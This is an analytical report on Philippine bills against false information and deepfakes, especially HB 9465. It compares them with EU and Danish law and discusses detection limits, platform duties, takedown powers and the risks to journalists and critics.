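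The Act, however, exempts personal information processed for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes, and it does not treat someone handling data for family or household affairs as a data controller. The Commission said that protection for satire, journalism and public-interest commentary depends on the circumstances, including whether the creator discloses that the media is synthetic. Congress wrote the law before deepfakes existed, and a court might read the exemption for artistic work more broadly than the Commission does.

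A victim can also sue under the Civil Code. Article 26 requires people to respect one another's dignity, privacy and peace of mind, and allows claims for damages and for an order to stop the offending conduct. The victim doesn't need the NBI or a prosecutor to take up the case, but does need money for a lawyer, and the defendant has to be found. Libel is another possibility if the clip damages the victim's reputation.

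For sexual images, the law depends on the victim's age and on how the offender made the image:

- The Anti-Photo and Video Voyeurism Act of 2009 deals with recordings of real sexual acts and private body parts, so it fits a wholly invented image poorly.
- The Safe Spaces Act of 2019 fits better because it covers sharing sexual photos, voice recordings or video without the victim's consent, as well as online impersonation.
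- A 2022 law on child sexual abuse material expressly includes computer-generated images of a person made to look like a child.

Rappler wrote that amendments to the Safe Spaces Act on AI-based sexual abuse "were passed" in January 2025, but it is unclear whether they became law. Senators were still hearing evidence on the problem that September, when the actress Angel Aquino described pornographic deepfakes of her.

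The police seem to want AI images labelled without waiting for Congress. In August 2026 they warned that people who make AI images of police officers could face legal action (Sarabia, 2026, *PNP warns of legal action over unlabeled AI images using police uniforms*). No general Philippine law requires such labels, so prosecutors would have to rely on another offence.

### The deepfake and likeness bills

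In May 2026 Rappler listed 13 pending bills on deepfakes, 11 in the House and two in the Senate. The table includes two of the House bills, both Senate bills, and two related proposals that were not on Rappler's list.

| Bill | Filed by | Main rule | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 250 | Lani Mercado-Revilla, Bryan Revilla and Ramon Jolo Revilla | Deepfakes must carry a label; harmful ones without a label bring up to 12 years in prison | Pending since July 2025 |
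| HB 3214 | Brian Raymund Yamsuan | No deepfake of a person without written consent | Pending in May 2026 |
| HB 3905 | Ziaur-Rahman Alonto Adiong | Penalties rise by one degree if the offender used AI | Pending in the House technology committee |
| SB 758 | Bam Aquino | People control their own likeness and can seek compensation; AI content must carry a label | Pending in the Senate science committee |
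| SB 782 | Francis Escudero | Using someone's physical attributes in any media without consent is a crime | Filed by August 2025 |
| SB 1714 | Robinhood Padilla | Similar to SB 758, but with wider rules on advertising, fraud and elections, and higher maximum fines | Pending in the Senate science committee |

The committee details come from *Regulating Risk*, Menon's survey for the Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine digital rights group. The Senate has since reorganised its committees, but there is no sign that either chamber has passed any of these bills.

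Yamsuan filed HB 3214 out of concern about AI fraud, according to Manila Bulletin's *Solon eyes law to protect Pinoys from deepfake scams* (2025). The bill would also let people register their likeness as a trademark, according to Asia IP's *Bill in Philippines urges people to register their likeness as trademarks* (2025). But they would have a right to their likeness without registering it, and Rappler noted that the bill does not specify what registration would add.

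HB 250, which the Policy Observatory published under the title *An Act to Combat the Malicious Use of Deepfake Technology* (2025), mainly requires deepfakes to carry a label. Consent is one of its exemptions, although Rappler described it as a requirement of every bill on its list. If the person shown has agreed in writing, the bill does not apply at all. A candidate could therefore release an unlabeled deepfake of himself, and voters would have no right to know it was fake.

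SB 782 appears to be the broadest proposal. It would impose criminal liability on anyone who creates, reproduces or publishes a person's physical attributes without consent, in any medium, according to Manila Bulletin's *Senate bill seeks to penalize misuse of AI to spread investment scams* (2025). Read literally, the bill could cover an ordinary news photograph of a senator. Escudero, then Senate president, was targeting scams and false information, so the bill would need a clear exemption to match his purpose.

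Several other House bills take narrower or more unusual approaches. HB 3425 would punish deepfakes of candidates or public officials within 60 days of an election if the maker intends to injure their reputation or deceive voters. HB 8773 would have deputies of the film and television classification board help monitor public platforms for suspected deepfakes. It is the closest of these bills to Matibag's request for monitoring, but it gives the job to a different agency. HB 807 deals only with sexual content and proposes up to 12 years in prison, or 20 if the victim is a minor, according to The Post's *House Bill Targets AI-Generated Deepfakes with Jail Time, Fines* (2025). Digital Policy Alert lists HB 2504 as the Digital Identity and Likeness Protection Council Bill, and the title alone suggests a more bureaucratic approach.

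### Denmark and the European Union

The explanatory note to SB 758 cites Denmark as a model. In *Individual rights to one's image*, Gallaga describes a Danish proposal to amend the Copyright Act. It would protect performers against realistic digital imitations of their performances, and everyone against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, unless they consent. People could take legal action without having to show that the imitation harmed the public.

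The Danish proposal exempts parody, caricature and satire. Gallaga, a former Philippine diplomat, found no such exemption in SB 758, which prohibits deepfakes without consent in misleading, sexual, political or unauthorised commercial contexts. She worried that officials could use the word "political" against legitimate criticism. Denmark's government planned to introduce its bill in the winter of 2025–26, but it is unclear whether parliament has enacted it.

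The European Union relies on labels instead. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. For evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. The disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers of generators already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks.

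A company in Europe can break Article 50 with a harmless video, but the usual penalty is an administrative fine. HB 9465 would apply only to people who intend serious harm, and they would face at least six years in prison. The bill mentions disclosure, but it would not serve the everyday purpose of a labelling law, which is to tell viewers what they are looking at.

### Four cases

The table compares HB 9465, as the Manila Bulletin describes it, with a simple rule that nobody may publish a realistic AI portrayal of a person without that person's consent. The simple rule has no exemptions, to show what a legislator drafting such a rule would have to fix.

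| Clip | HB 9465 | Simple consent rule |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled parody in which the president sings about his own unpopularity | Lawful | Unlawful unless the president agrees |
| An unlabelled video in which a candidate appears to rescue flood victims | Probably lawful | Lawful if the candidate agrees |
| A fake confession in which a candidate admits taking bribes | Probably not an offence | Unlawful |
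| A fake investment advertisement with a celebrity's face | An offence if the scammer intended substantial economic harm | Unlawful |

The parody would not violate HB 9465 because it is labeled, is satire, and threatens no public service, any one of which would be enough. Under the consent rule, the president could block it by not giving consent.

Neither approach deals well with the flood video. The candidate wants votes, which is not one of the bill's examples of public harm, and he would probably consent to a video that makes him look heroic. Lokin (2025) notes in *Imperceptible Sleights* that candidates themselves have begun using deepfakes because they are cheap and quick to produce, so the case is realistic. A European-style label would at least warn voters, as Comelec's disclosure rule for the 2025 elections was meant to do.

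The fake confession could decide a close election and still fall outside the bill's harm test. The candidate could complain of libel or go to the Privacy Commission, but if the clip appeared two days before the vote, either step would probably come too late to undo the damage. HB 3425 fits better because intent to deceive voters would be enough, and it could also cover the flood video.

The scam is the case where prosecutors need a new law least, because they can already charge identity theft and fraud. A consent rule would still help the celebrity, who may have lost no money and so cannot file a fraud complaint as a victim. It would not help anyone find a scammer who works abroad under a false name.

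### Consent and satire

The best argument for requiring consent is that a deepfake can injure someone even when nobody believes it. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic video may feel much the same humiliation even if the video is labeled as AI-generated. Under HB 9465 she would have to persuade prosecutors that the maker intended to harm the public, which he probably didn't. In their *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), privacy regulators expressed a similar concern about intimate and defamatory images that people make with tools built into social media platforms.

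Consent rules also help people who are not famous. Gallaga argues that celebrities have the money and influence to fight unauthorised images, while ordinary people need a legal remedy. If someone cloned a teacher's voice and used it to insult her pupils' parents, she could show that she never agreed to it, which is much easier than proving what the maker intended.

Critics need to depict politicians, and cartoonists do so without asking permission. If realistic AI depictions required consent, the politicians with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse it. HB 6632 would also extend a person's control over their likeness to 50 years after death. If that covered people who have already died, the heirs of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos Sr., including the current president, could object to AI portrayals of him until 2039.

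Sponsors have tried to meet this objection with exemptions. According to Rappler, the bills generally exempt satire, parody, news reporting and art if the creator discloses the use of AI and the content is not malicious. The protection this offers depends largely on how "malicious" is interpreted. HB 5558 would remove the exemption if a parody amounts to misinformation that may cause concrete harm to someone's reputation. Political satire often tries to damage a reputation, so its targets could argue that the exemption doesn't apply.

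In VERA Files' *Comelec urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content*, Oliver Xavier Reyes, a law lecturer at the University of the Philippines, suggested content-neutral rules for social media platforms, which would avoid judging political content. A requirement to label AI-generated material could be content-neutral if it applied equally to praise and criticism.

Congress could reasonably combine the two approaches. A consent rule makes most sense for sexual images and advertising, where the person shown has a strong interest and the public loses little. For political clips, a label is enough to inform viewers and does not give politicians a veto. Matibag's phrase "good or bad" does not distinguish between these uses, so a bill that followed it closely would probably restrict too much political speech.

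### Can investigators prove that a clip is AI-made?

Detection software is not reliable enough to settle a criminal case by itself. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on images, video and audio that had circulated online in 2024. The leading open-source detectors had done well on older test collections, but their scores fell by about half on this material. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since then, and one year's results are weak evidence of how a tool will handle a clip from the next.

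Detecting AI-generated media is also harder in real investigations than in tests. Platforms compress uploaded videos, which may destroy the traces a detector looks for. Phones now use AI to sharpen ordinary photographs, so a detector may correctly find AI processing in a picture of something that really happened.

Even a detector with a low error rate will wrongly flag many genuine clips if investigators scan enough of them. Suppose the NBI buys one that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. It scans 10,000 political videos, of which 100 are fake. The detector finds 90 of the fakes but also flags 495 genuine videos, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged clips are AI-made. The tool could help investigators decide what to examine, but its flags would be a poor reason to accuse anyone.

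There is usually better evidence than a detector's result, if investigators can get it. They may find the original footage that someone altered, or prove that the person shown was somewhere else. With a warrant, they might get project files from a suspect's computer or records from the company that runs the generator. These could also show who made the clip, which a detector cannot do. In the "polvoron" case, a defence lawyer would certainly ask why the NBI's explanation of the video changed.

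A detector's mistake could do the most damage when a recording is genuine. If an official recorded taking a bribe says the recording is a deepfake and a detector wrongly flags it as one, the whistleblower who released it could become the suspect. The prosecution would still have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but the whistleblower might need to pay for an expert long before a trial.

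## What would platforms have to do, and who could order content removed?

HB 9465 would require social media companies to open an office in the Philippines, explain content removals to users and disclose paid political content. The largest companies would also have to undergo yearly audits and appoint someone to deal with the government on takedown requests. None of the published descriptions of the bill mentions a power to order a platform to remove a post, but at least two Senate proposals would create such a power.

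### Duties for every platform

The bill covers social networks, messaging services and content-sharing platforms, according to the Rappler article that MEXC reposted. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Media Anti-False Information Act (HB 9465) including content moderation regulation* also lists search engines, internet providers and cloud storage companies, but it is unclear whether all of them would have the same duties. Manila Bulletin gives the fullest account of what a platform would have to do:

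- set up a legal entity or permanent office in the Philippines that can receive summonses and official notices
- give users a way to report unlawful content, and act on their reports
- explain why it has removed or restricted something, and let users appeal
- disclose sponsored content, political advertisements and paid campaigns
- submit a transparency report every year

The bill would also ban "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Media Anti-False Information Act (HB 9465) including design requirements*. One example would be an appeal button reachable only through five menus.

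The local office could help the NBI more than anything else on this list. If Meta had a legal entity in Manila that had to accept official papers, investigators could serve a warrant there instead of going through the Justice Department and international agreements. The parent company might still withhold some records by arguing that its local staff do not control them. US law generally stops American companies from giving the content of private messages to a foreign government without a treaty request or a special agreement. Login records and subscriber details, which matter most in tracing a troll farm, are easier to obtain.

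The disclosure duty would probably reveal less than it seems to. A platform knows about the advertisements it sells, but not about a payment that a strategist makes to an influencer through a temporary company. A complete public list of Facebook advertisements in 2022 would have shown nothing from Marcos's campaign, which registered no spending on them. "Paid campaigns" might be meant to cover hidden payments, but for platforms to disclose them, the law would also have to make the influencer or the client declare them.

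The value of the transparency reports depends on how much detail the DICT requires. Totals alone, like those from TikTok and the NBI, would add little. A useful report would list how many networks a platform had removed, how large they were and whom they supported.

### Extra duties for the largest platforms

Platforms whose average monthly users equal at least 10% of the national population would have further duties. The 2024 census counted about 112.7 million people, so the threshold would be roughly 11.3 million users. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok each have several times that many in the Philippines.

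The DICT could also set "risk-based thresholds" that bring in smaller platforms. Human Rights Watch says the department would publish its criteria every year, and worries that the bill would increase government control over major independent media outlets as well as social networks. The concern about media outlets is plausible, because a news site that hosts users' messages might count as a platform. Rappler, for instance, has worked with community newspapers to create public chat rooms, according to Chua. A threshold based only on the number of users would give the department less room to choose targets.

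Each designated platform would have to assess every year how its service might cause widespread harm, and plan how to reduce the risks. It would also have to pay for an independent annual audit, appoint a senior compliance officer and open some of its data to approved researchers. A liaison officer would work with the DICT on takedown requests. VERA Files' *Fact check* shows that Sandro Marcos's original bill already required platforms to appoint a liaison officer.

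Another House proposal, HB 4562, would have the liaison officer handle rapid takedown requests about threats to national security or public order, according to MEXC's *Congress wants to regulate social media. Here’s what’s on the table* (2026), a Rappler repost. The published accounts of HB 9465 do not mention that limit. Human Rights Watch reported that HB 9465's sponsors told the House any person or entity, including the government, could make a request.

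### What the DICT would control

The DICT would supervise the platforms and accredit many of the people who are supposed to act as a check on them.

If Facebook removed a post and rejected the user's appeal, the user could take the case to an out-of-court dispute body instead of suing. Bulatlat reports that the bill describes these bodies as independent institutions, but they would need DICT accreditation. The Council for People's Development and Governance, a network of Philippine non-government organisations, fears that the DICT would accredit only "state-aligned entities".

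The other group is the "vetted researchers", who could use platform data to study systemic risks. Either the DICT or the National Privacy Commission could accredit them. Choosing the Commission might not keep accreditation separate from the DICT, because the Commission is attached to the DICT by law, although the law also calls it independent.

Representative Renee Co asked how the House could be sure that the researchers would not favour certain narratives. Antonino Roman III, one of the sponsors, replied that independent fact-checkers, not the vetted researchers, would verify content. This partly answers her, since researchers who cannot rule on individual posts can do less harm. But accreditation would still determine who can study the government's own supporters. A department that disliked the 2023 estimate of covert campaign spending, for example, could refuse data to the academics who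 produced it.

Roman's answer also leaves open who would choose the fact-checkers and what would follow from their findings. Under Facebook's current arrangement, fact-checkers cannot remove posts. Gemma Mendoza, who leads Rappler's research on disinformation, told senators in December 2025 that fact-checkers rate posts and the platform decides whether to label, demote or remove them (MEXC, *Senate panel to subpoena Meta over repeated snub of hearing on disinformation*, 2025).

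### The fines

A platform that fails to meet its duties "without lawful excuse" would be fined 1 million to 10 million pesos (about US$16,000 to US$162,000), according to the wording Human Rights Watch quotes. Bulatlat says these fines are for second and later offences. That fits the Manila Bulletin's report that sanctions start with warnings and compliance orders, so a platform would probably not be fined for a first failure.

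Even the maximum fine of US$162,000 is tiny for a large company. Meta, whose 2024 revenue was about US$164 billion, took in that much roughly every half minute.

For grave and repeated violations, the DICT could fine a very large platform up to 6% of its annual gross revenue. Human Rights Watch does not say which revenue counts, but the Manila Bulletin and Bulatlat specify Philippine revenue. If a company earned 20 billion pesos a year in the country, the maximum would be 1.2 billion pesos, or 120 times the highest ordinary fine. An international company may record Philippine advertising sales through an affiliate in another country, and the maximum fine could be much smaller if the bill did not count those sales.

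### Can anyone compel removal under the House bill?

The DICT probably could not order content removed directly. Human Rights Watch says large platforms would have to "coordinate" with the department on takedown and moderation requests, and Rappler uses the same verb. If the bill let the department issue takedown orders, its critics would almost certainly have quoted the clause. The *Disini* ruling also gave the sponsors a good reason to avoid such a power.

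Under HB 9465, authorities would still be asking platforms to remove content, but platforms would have a legal duty to deal with the requests. At an undated Senate hearing, Police Colonel Alex Lorenzo of the anti-cybercrime group said his unit can currently only ask platforms to remove posts, and the platforms decide under their own standards. The Global Filipino Magazine's *Senator asks if online character attacks on top officials should be taken* also quotes Khersien Bautista, a Justice Department lawyer, as saying authorities cannot compel immediate compliance.

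The pressure this creates depends on what counts as a failure to coordinate. Suppose a DICT official asks Facebook to remove a post saying that a governor's relief packs contain poisoned rice. Facebook reviews the post, decides it breaks no rule and refuses. Facebook has complied if its duty is only to answer requests properly. But if the DICT treats the refusal itself as a violation, it could issue a compliance order and then a fine, and the request would work much like a takedown order. Facebook would argue that a reasoned refusal is a "lawful excuse", but the DICT would be the first to decide whether it is.

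If Facebook removes the post, the user must get an explanation and can appeal, first to Facebook and then to a dispute body. The department that asked for the removal would also accredit that body. Congress could fix this fairly easily by having someone else accredit the dispute bodies and by stating that refusing a request is never a violation in itself.

Any direct power would also have to withstand court challenges. In November 2025 a local court voided a 2022 order by the National Telecommunications Commission to block Bulatlat and 25 other websites, Chua reported. The case shows that agencies have tried to block sites since *Disini*, and that publishers can challenge them in court. But a newspaper has more reason to spend years on a case, and more money to do it, than someone who has lost one Facebook post.

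### How the bill compares with European law

Much of this comes, directly or indirectly, from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Tourkochoriti (2026), in *Platform Regulation in the US and the EU*, traces the Act to an earlier code of conduct and discusses the procedural rights it gives users, including the right to learn why a platform removed a post.

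Human Rights Watch complained that HB 9465 requires platforms to give users an "SoR" but doesn't define the abbreviation. It almost certainly means "statement of reasons", the European Act's term for the explanation a platform owes a user, and the drafters seem to have copied the abbreviation without its definition.

| | HB 9465 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Very large platform | 10% of the population (about 11.3 million users), or other DICT criteria | 45 million users in the EU, about 10% of the population |
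| Supervisor of very large platforms | The DICT | The European Commission |
| Highest fine | 6% of Philippine annual gross revenue | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Who approves dispute bodies | The DICT | An independent national coordinator |
| Who approves researchers | The DICT or the National Privacy Commission | An independent national coordinator |
| Prison for spreading false information | 6 to 12 years | None |

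The most important difference is the regulator. Every EU country must name a coordinator that acts independently and takes no instructions from its government. The European Commission is less independent, because it is a political executive that proposes laws as well as enforcing this one, but no national government can dismiss it or tell it which platform to investigate. The DICT is an ordinary executive department, and the president can replace its secretary at any time.

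The DICT would decide whether a platform had done enough about fake accounts, including accounts that supported the president. This matters because both main political camps in the Philippines have benefited from covert influence operations. Representative Antonio Tinio, who opposes the bill, said that any regulation should come from a body with some "semblance of autonomy". Lordan Suan, the bill's sponsor, replied to such objections that if nobody can trust the government to implement its own laws, the same argument defeats every law. He is right that distrust alone can't settle the matter, but his answer doesn't address Tinio's question about which part of the government should do the job.

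The European Act also distinguishes false information from unlawful content, and it does not make lying a crime. Courts and authorities can order removals under other laws, and the Act sets out what these orders must contain, including the legal basis and the exact location of the content. Very large platforms must assess the risks from disinformation, but they can respond by changing how their systems recommend posts or by removing fake accounts, without deleting every false claim.

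In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers. The Commission did not have to decide whether any post was true to find these violations.

HB 9465 creates a harder problem for platforms because its main offence depends on the speaker's state of mind. A strategist who invents the poisoned-rice story and a resident who believes it may post the same words, and a moderator who sees only the text cannot tell which post is unlawful. Platforms could look for signs of a network, such as shared devices or coordinated posting, but a user's report about a single post would rarely contain that evidence.

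### The Senate bills

Several Senate bills cover the subject, and some would give officials much stronger powers than the House bill would. Vicente "Tito" Sotto III, who was Senate president until May, filed SB 191 and SB 1441, and Robinhood Padilla filed SB 1490, according to UNTV News.

| Proposal | Author | Main purpose | Who could order removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 191, Anti-False Content and Fake News Act | Sotto | Punish the deliberate spread of harmful false content | The Justice Department's Office of Cybercrime |
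| SB 1441, on algorithms | Sotto | Make platforms disclose how they rank posts | No order power reported |
| SB 1490, Anti-Troll Farm Act | Padilla | Criminalise running, financing or concealing a troll farm | No order power reported |
| "Senate version" that critics describe | Not named | Set up a Digital Media Integrity Council | The council, within 48 hours |

**SB 1490** is the closest of these to what Matibag asked for. It would criminalise operating, financing or concealing an organised troll farm, and UNTV News reports fines of up to 10 million pesos for organisations. It also covers the use of public funds, government facilities or equipment for coordinated disinformation. That would fit many of the operators Ong and Cabañes interviewed, who were junior staff in politicians' offices. Prosecutors would find the use of office computers and payrolls easier to prove than a strategist's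 intentions. The bill's breadth would depend on how it defines a troll farm, since volunteers in a campaign group chat also post together.

**SB 1441** would require large platforms to disclose how their recommendation algorithms promote, demote or suppress posts, especially political ones, and to submit to audits. Sotto argued in the bill's explanatory note that these systems favour sensational content over verified journalism. Platforms would also have to rank accredited news above political posts from ordinary users and unauthenticated pages, and news would have a "presumption of credibility".

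Platforms would keep a register of verified news sources, which journalism associations and regulators would validate. This might help established newspapers compete with anonymous pages. But a resident's video of an empty relief warehouse would rank below a newspaper report that quotes an official saying the warehouse is full. Regulators would also help decide who counts as a news source, and one regulator had the news site Bulatlat blocked in 2022.

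SB 191 would let the Office of Cybercrime order a correction, a takedown, a block on access to content, or a preventive takedown. A 2019 press release from the Senate of the Philippines describes an earlier Sotto bill with the first three orders, which the police and the NBI would have enforced. Human Rights Watch objected at the time that the earlier bill would make a government department "the arbiter of permissible online material".

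Supporters of SB 191 say existing remedies are too slow, and they have a point. A false report of a dam collapse can cause a panic within an hour, before a court hears the case. The bill provides for due process and appeals, but it may not require the prior decision by a judge that *Disini* called for. A preventive takedown looks especially vulnerable to challenge on that ground.

The bill's test of harm is also much looser. Josalee Deinla of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers told CIVICUS that the test covers harm to individuals, public order or national interests, whereas HB 9465 requires harm to be material and concrete. A story that embarrassed one official could therefore meet the looser test.

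Some supporters of HB 9465 compare it with Singapore's law on online falsehoods, according to Cepeda, though Ong argues that the comparison doesn't work. Singapore's law lets ministers themselves order corrections and takedowns, and SB 191 is closer to it on removal than HB 9465 is.

Padilla showed how an official might stretch such a power when he chaired the hearing at which Lorenzo spoke. He described a recent online attack on Sotto's character and asked whether it threatened national security, because Sotto, as Senate president, holds the country's third-highest post. Lorenzo did not agree, and said platforms set their own standards. If SB 191 had been law, an official under pressure from a senator could have used that power.

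**The Digital Media Integrity Council** would work even faster. According to CMFR (2026), it could order removal within 48 hours after finding that a complaint had "sufficient basis". Carlo Nazareno of Democracy.net.ph said executive agencies would make up most of its members and that it would have "internet content takedown powers". CMFR attributes the council to "the Senate version" without giving a bill number. Rappler counted five Senate bills on false content in May, so the council may be in one of those that the committee did not take up in December.

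"Sufficient basis" is a low standard for removing speech, and Nazareno noted that takedowns need a court order. A law can still require a judge to decide quickly. A 2018 French law gives a judge 48 hours to decide whether to stop certain false claims during the three months before a national election. A Philippine law could also give the decision to a judge, with the same deadline.

In the House, HB 8734 would let a permanent Comelec unit issue 24-hour orders against deepfakes, false election schedules and incitement to violence. A fast order suits a false polling date, which officials can check against the calendar, but it is much harder to judge whether a candidate's speech amounts to incitement. HB 4786 goes further and would require platforms to obtain a five-year franchise from Congress. The broadcaster ABS-CBN has operated without a franchise since 2020, when Congress refused to renew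 it, so platforms would have good reason to fear offending legislators.

### Should every account have a verified owner?

At the December hearing, Sotto also suggested limiting each person to one social media account, possibly linked to the national ID. He argued that anonymity makes troll farms possible. A House bill, HB 8603, would require every account to go through the national ID system.

Registration would make it harder for one person to run 50 accounts, although a strategist could still pay 50 people to use their own. Such rules have a mixed record. South Korea required large websites to check the identities of people who posted comments, but its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that the public benefit did not justify the limits on anonymous speech. The Philippines already requires people to register SIM cards, but fake accounts were still common in the 2025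 campaign.

Requiring users to verify their identities would hurt people who have an honest reason to hide their names, such as a clerk exposing theft in a mayor's office. Platforms would also hold identity records that criminals could steal and officials could demand. A lighter rule might require verification only for accounts that buy political advertising or reach very large audiences.

### Too weak or too strong?

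Two criticisms of HB 9465's platform rules seem to conflict. Deinla thinks the rules are too weak because the bill puts its heaviest burden on individual speakers, while the companies that amplify disinformation and profit from it face warnings and administrative penalties. Former representative Arlene Brosas fears that the 6% fine is large enough to make platforms delete lawful posts.

Both could be right, because they are talking about different penalties. A 10-million-peso fine will not change how Facebook recommends videos. A fine of 6% might, but if the DICT imposed it for ignoring takedown requests, the easiest way to avoid it would be to remove whatever the department asked about, since a platform loses little by deleting one user's lawful post. The appeal system reduces the risk to lawful posts, though many people won't appeal over a post that is already two weeks old. The fines would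 do more good if they punished failures that an auditor can check, such as a missing advertising archive or a network of fake accounts left online after repeated warnings.

The penalties Deinla compares are for different conduct. The speaker who goes to prison must have intended serious harm, whereas a platform may only have failed to file a report. But a platform that knowingly earned money from a dangerous campaign might also face only a light penalty. According to CMFR, Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, says the bill contains a "liability shield" that sets an "insurmountable bar" to treating social media companies as active participants. Some protection for hosts makes sense, because a company that was liable for every false post would remove far too much. European law protects a host unless it knows about illegal content and fails to act.

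In Bulatlat's *Getting the solution right* (2026), dozens of newsrooms and press groups said the pending bills do not make platforms meaningfully accountable. They asked for independent audits, disclosure of political advertising and more openness about recommendation systems. HB 9465 already includes the first two, at least for large platforms, and Deinla says it also deals with recommendation systems. The criticism is therefore too sweeping for the House bill, though it is fairer if the groups meant that audits would achieve little under a regulator they do not trust.

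A more serious gap is that the bill has no specific safeguards for personal information when large platforms open their internal data to audits. An auditor checking for fake accounts may need to see login locations, device details and contact lists, which could also show who organised a protest. The Data Privacy Act would still apply, but it lets public authorities process data for their legal functions. The bill therefore needs its own limits on what the DICT can see and keep, and most audits could use data without names.

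A specific complaint can already help identify the people behind abusive accounts without general access to everyone's data. Chua reported that an anti-disinformation group obtained identifying details from Meta about accounts that had red-tagged a journalist in Mindanao, or accused the journalist of links to communist rebels. The group got the details through arbitration that the National Privacy Commission arranged.

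The sponsors have not addressed the data problem in their published replies. Roman said more generally that doing too little would leave people exposed to real harm, while doing too much could chill lawful speech. On 27 July, Sandro Marcos called the concerns about censorship "very valid" and said that senators could add safeguards in their own version or through amendments, according to GMA News' *Sandro Marcos*. This concession is useful, but the House text stays as it is unless the Senate acts.

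### What the platforms have said

None of the major platforms appears to have taken a public position on HB 9465. Meta sent an excuse letter instead of attending the Senate hearing in December 2025. Padilla complained that the company had been making excuses since the previous Congress, and the committee agreed to subpoena it for the next hearing. TikTok sent its head of government affairs, Yves Gonzalez.

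The companies may have objections that they haven't made public, perhaps because they prefer to lobby privately or see little reason to attack a bill that is stuck in the Senate. Their record in Europe suggests that they would consider withdrawing a service rather than accept costly rules. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when stricter disclosure requirements took effect in October 2025. If they did the same in the Philippines, campaigns might spend even more on influencers, and those payments are harder to trace.

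The government has since shifted its pressure on Meta towards child safety. In September 2026 the House called on Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to face the DICT at a hearing on social media safety, and the DICT said Meta was lagging in protecting young users, according to Xinhua's *Philippine House summons Meta CEO to social media safety hearing* (2026).

Platforms may also face child-safety rules before the law the NBI requested. On 8 October the Senate passed SB 2424, which would bar people under 18 from social media. Four days later the House passed HB 11566, which would set the minimum age at 13 and require parental consent for older minors. Interaksyon's *Lawmakers urged to balance child online safety with digital rights* (2026) reports that a conference committee still has to reconcile the two. At a forum on 22 October, industry and legal participants asked Congress to protect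 children without unnecessarily limiting privacy and expression.

Either age limit would require platforms to check their users' ages, and they may ask adults for identity documents to do so. Filipinos could therefore lose some of their anonymity online even if Sotto's proposal fails.

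## Could the law be used against critics and journalists?

Officials could use HB 9465 against critics and journalists, though starting a case would be much easier than winning one. Because prosecutors would have to prove intent, a careful court should acquit most reporters and activists. But people under investigation can lose a job, have to pay a lawyer or spend months in jail before any court rules. Philippine libel and terrorism cases show how long a ruling can take.

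### The sponsors' case

The sponsors say the bill would be hard to misuse because, as Lordan Suan told the House, prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or recklessness, specific intent, and a link to harm. A case missing any of the three would fail. A prosecution over a bitter post about the president, for example, would normally fail for lack of specific intent.

They also point to the bill's list of protected speech, which includes journalism, satire and criticism of officials. Speaker Dy said the bill does not punish dissent, political opposition or honest mistakes, Manila Bulletin reported.

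Some opponents feared that a hostile government would ignore all this. Suan replied that the same distrust would be an argument against every law. Antonino Roman III made a similar point about harassment suits, according to the Rappler article that MEXC reposted. He said that nothing stops people from filing frivolous cases under other laws either.

Both men have a point, but a law on false information would be easier to abuse than a law against theft. Police who want to frame someone for theft need a missing object and a witness. Under a false-information law, they could start with an article the person had published, which might well be about the police.

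### Who opposes the bill

In the House, the objections came mainly from the Makabayan bloc, a group of left-wing party-list representatives. One member, Antonio Tinio, said the military and the defence secretary already describe groups like his as terrorists who spread fake news. His colleague Renee Co feared the bill would affect human rights defenders and critics who reject the government's account of events, according to Visayan Daily Star's *Differentiating disinformation and dissent*.

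Journalists organised more slowly. On 23 July the Movement for Media Safety Philippines and other press groups published a statement asking Congress to reject HB 9465 and its Senate equivalent. Cepeda reported that 67 newsrooms and more than 80 journalists had signed it by 10 August. A coalition of civil society groups issued a position paper against the bill on 25 July.

Rappler, VERA Files and PCIJ, which have published much of what the public knows about Philippine troll farms, signed the statement against the bill, according to the list in Bulatlat. They are frequent targets of these networks and would benefit from a law that worked, so their opposition carries some weight. They also have an interest in avoiding new criminal liability for publishers. The Inquirer supported the bill in an editorial, though at least two of its journalists signed the statement.

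### Are the terms too vague?

Human Rights Watch's *‘False Information’ Bill Open to Abuse* warns that officials could use the bill to suppress criticism of police operations, because its definition of harm includes obstructing "essential government functions". Suppose a reporter writes that officers shot a man who had already surrendered, and witnesses then stop cooperating and the operation stalls. The police could call the report false and argue that it obstructed their work, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the reporter at least suspected the report was untrue and wanted to cause the obstruction.

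Prosecutors could easily allege that someone intended to harm the public, but proving it would be hard because few people write such an intention down. Prosecutors would have to infer it from the circumstances. In this example, they might cite the reporter's long record of criticising the police. Bulatlat reported that Representative Sarah Jane Elago, explaining her vote against the bill, said its reliance on specific intent left it open to abuse. Such a requirement normally protects the accused, but she may have had this kind of inference in mind.

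In another example Co gave the House, protesters calling for an official's resignation over alleged corruption prevent him from entering his office, and he later says the allegations are false. She asked whether this would count as a threat to national security. It should not, especially if the protesters believed what they said. But the published extracts from the bill do not define such a threat, so the NBI or a prosecutor would have to decide first.

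Published accounts of the bill's definitions differ. Josalee Deinla, secretary-general of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers, told CIVICUS that "false information" means any demonstrably false statement presented as fact. Bulatlat described it more loosely, in terms that could be read to include true but misleading statements. Deinla also said that "disinformation" covers reckless disregard for the truth, while Bulatlat mentioned only statements known to be false. If she is right, true statements are safer than Bulatlat's wording suggests, but the foreign offence is easier to prove. She complained that the prohibited acts draw on both definitions, so the accused have to guess which one applies.

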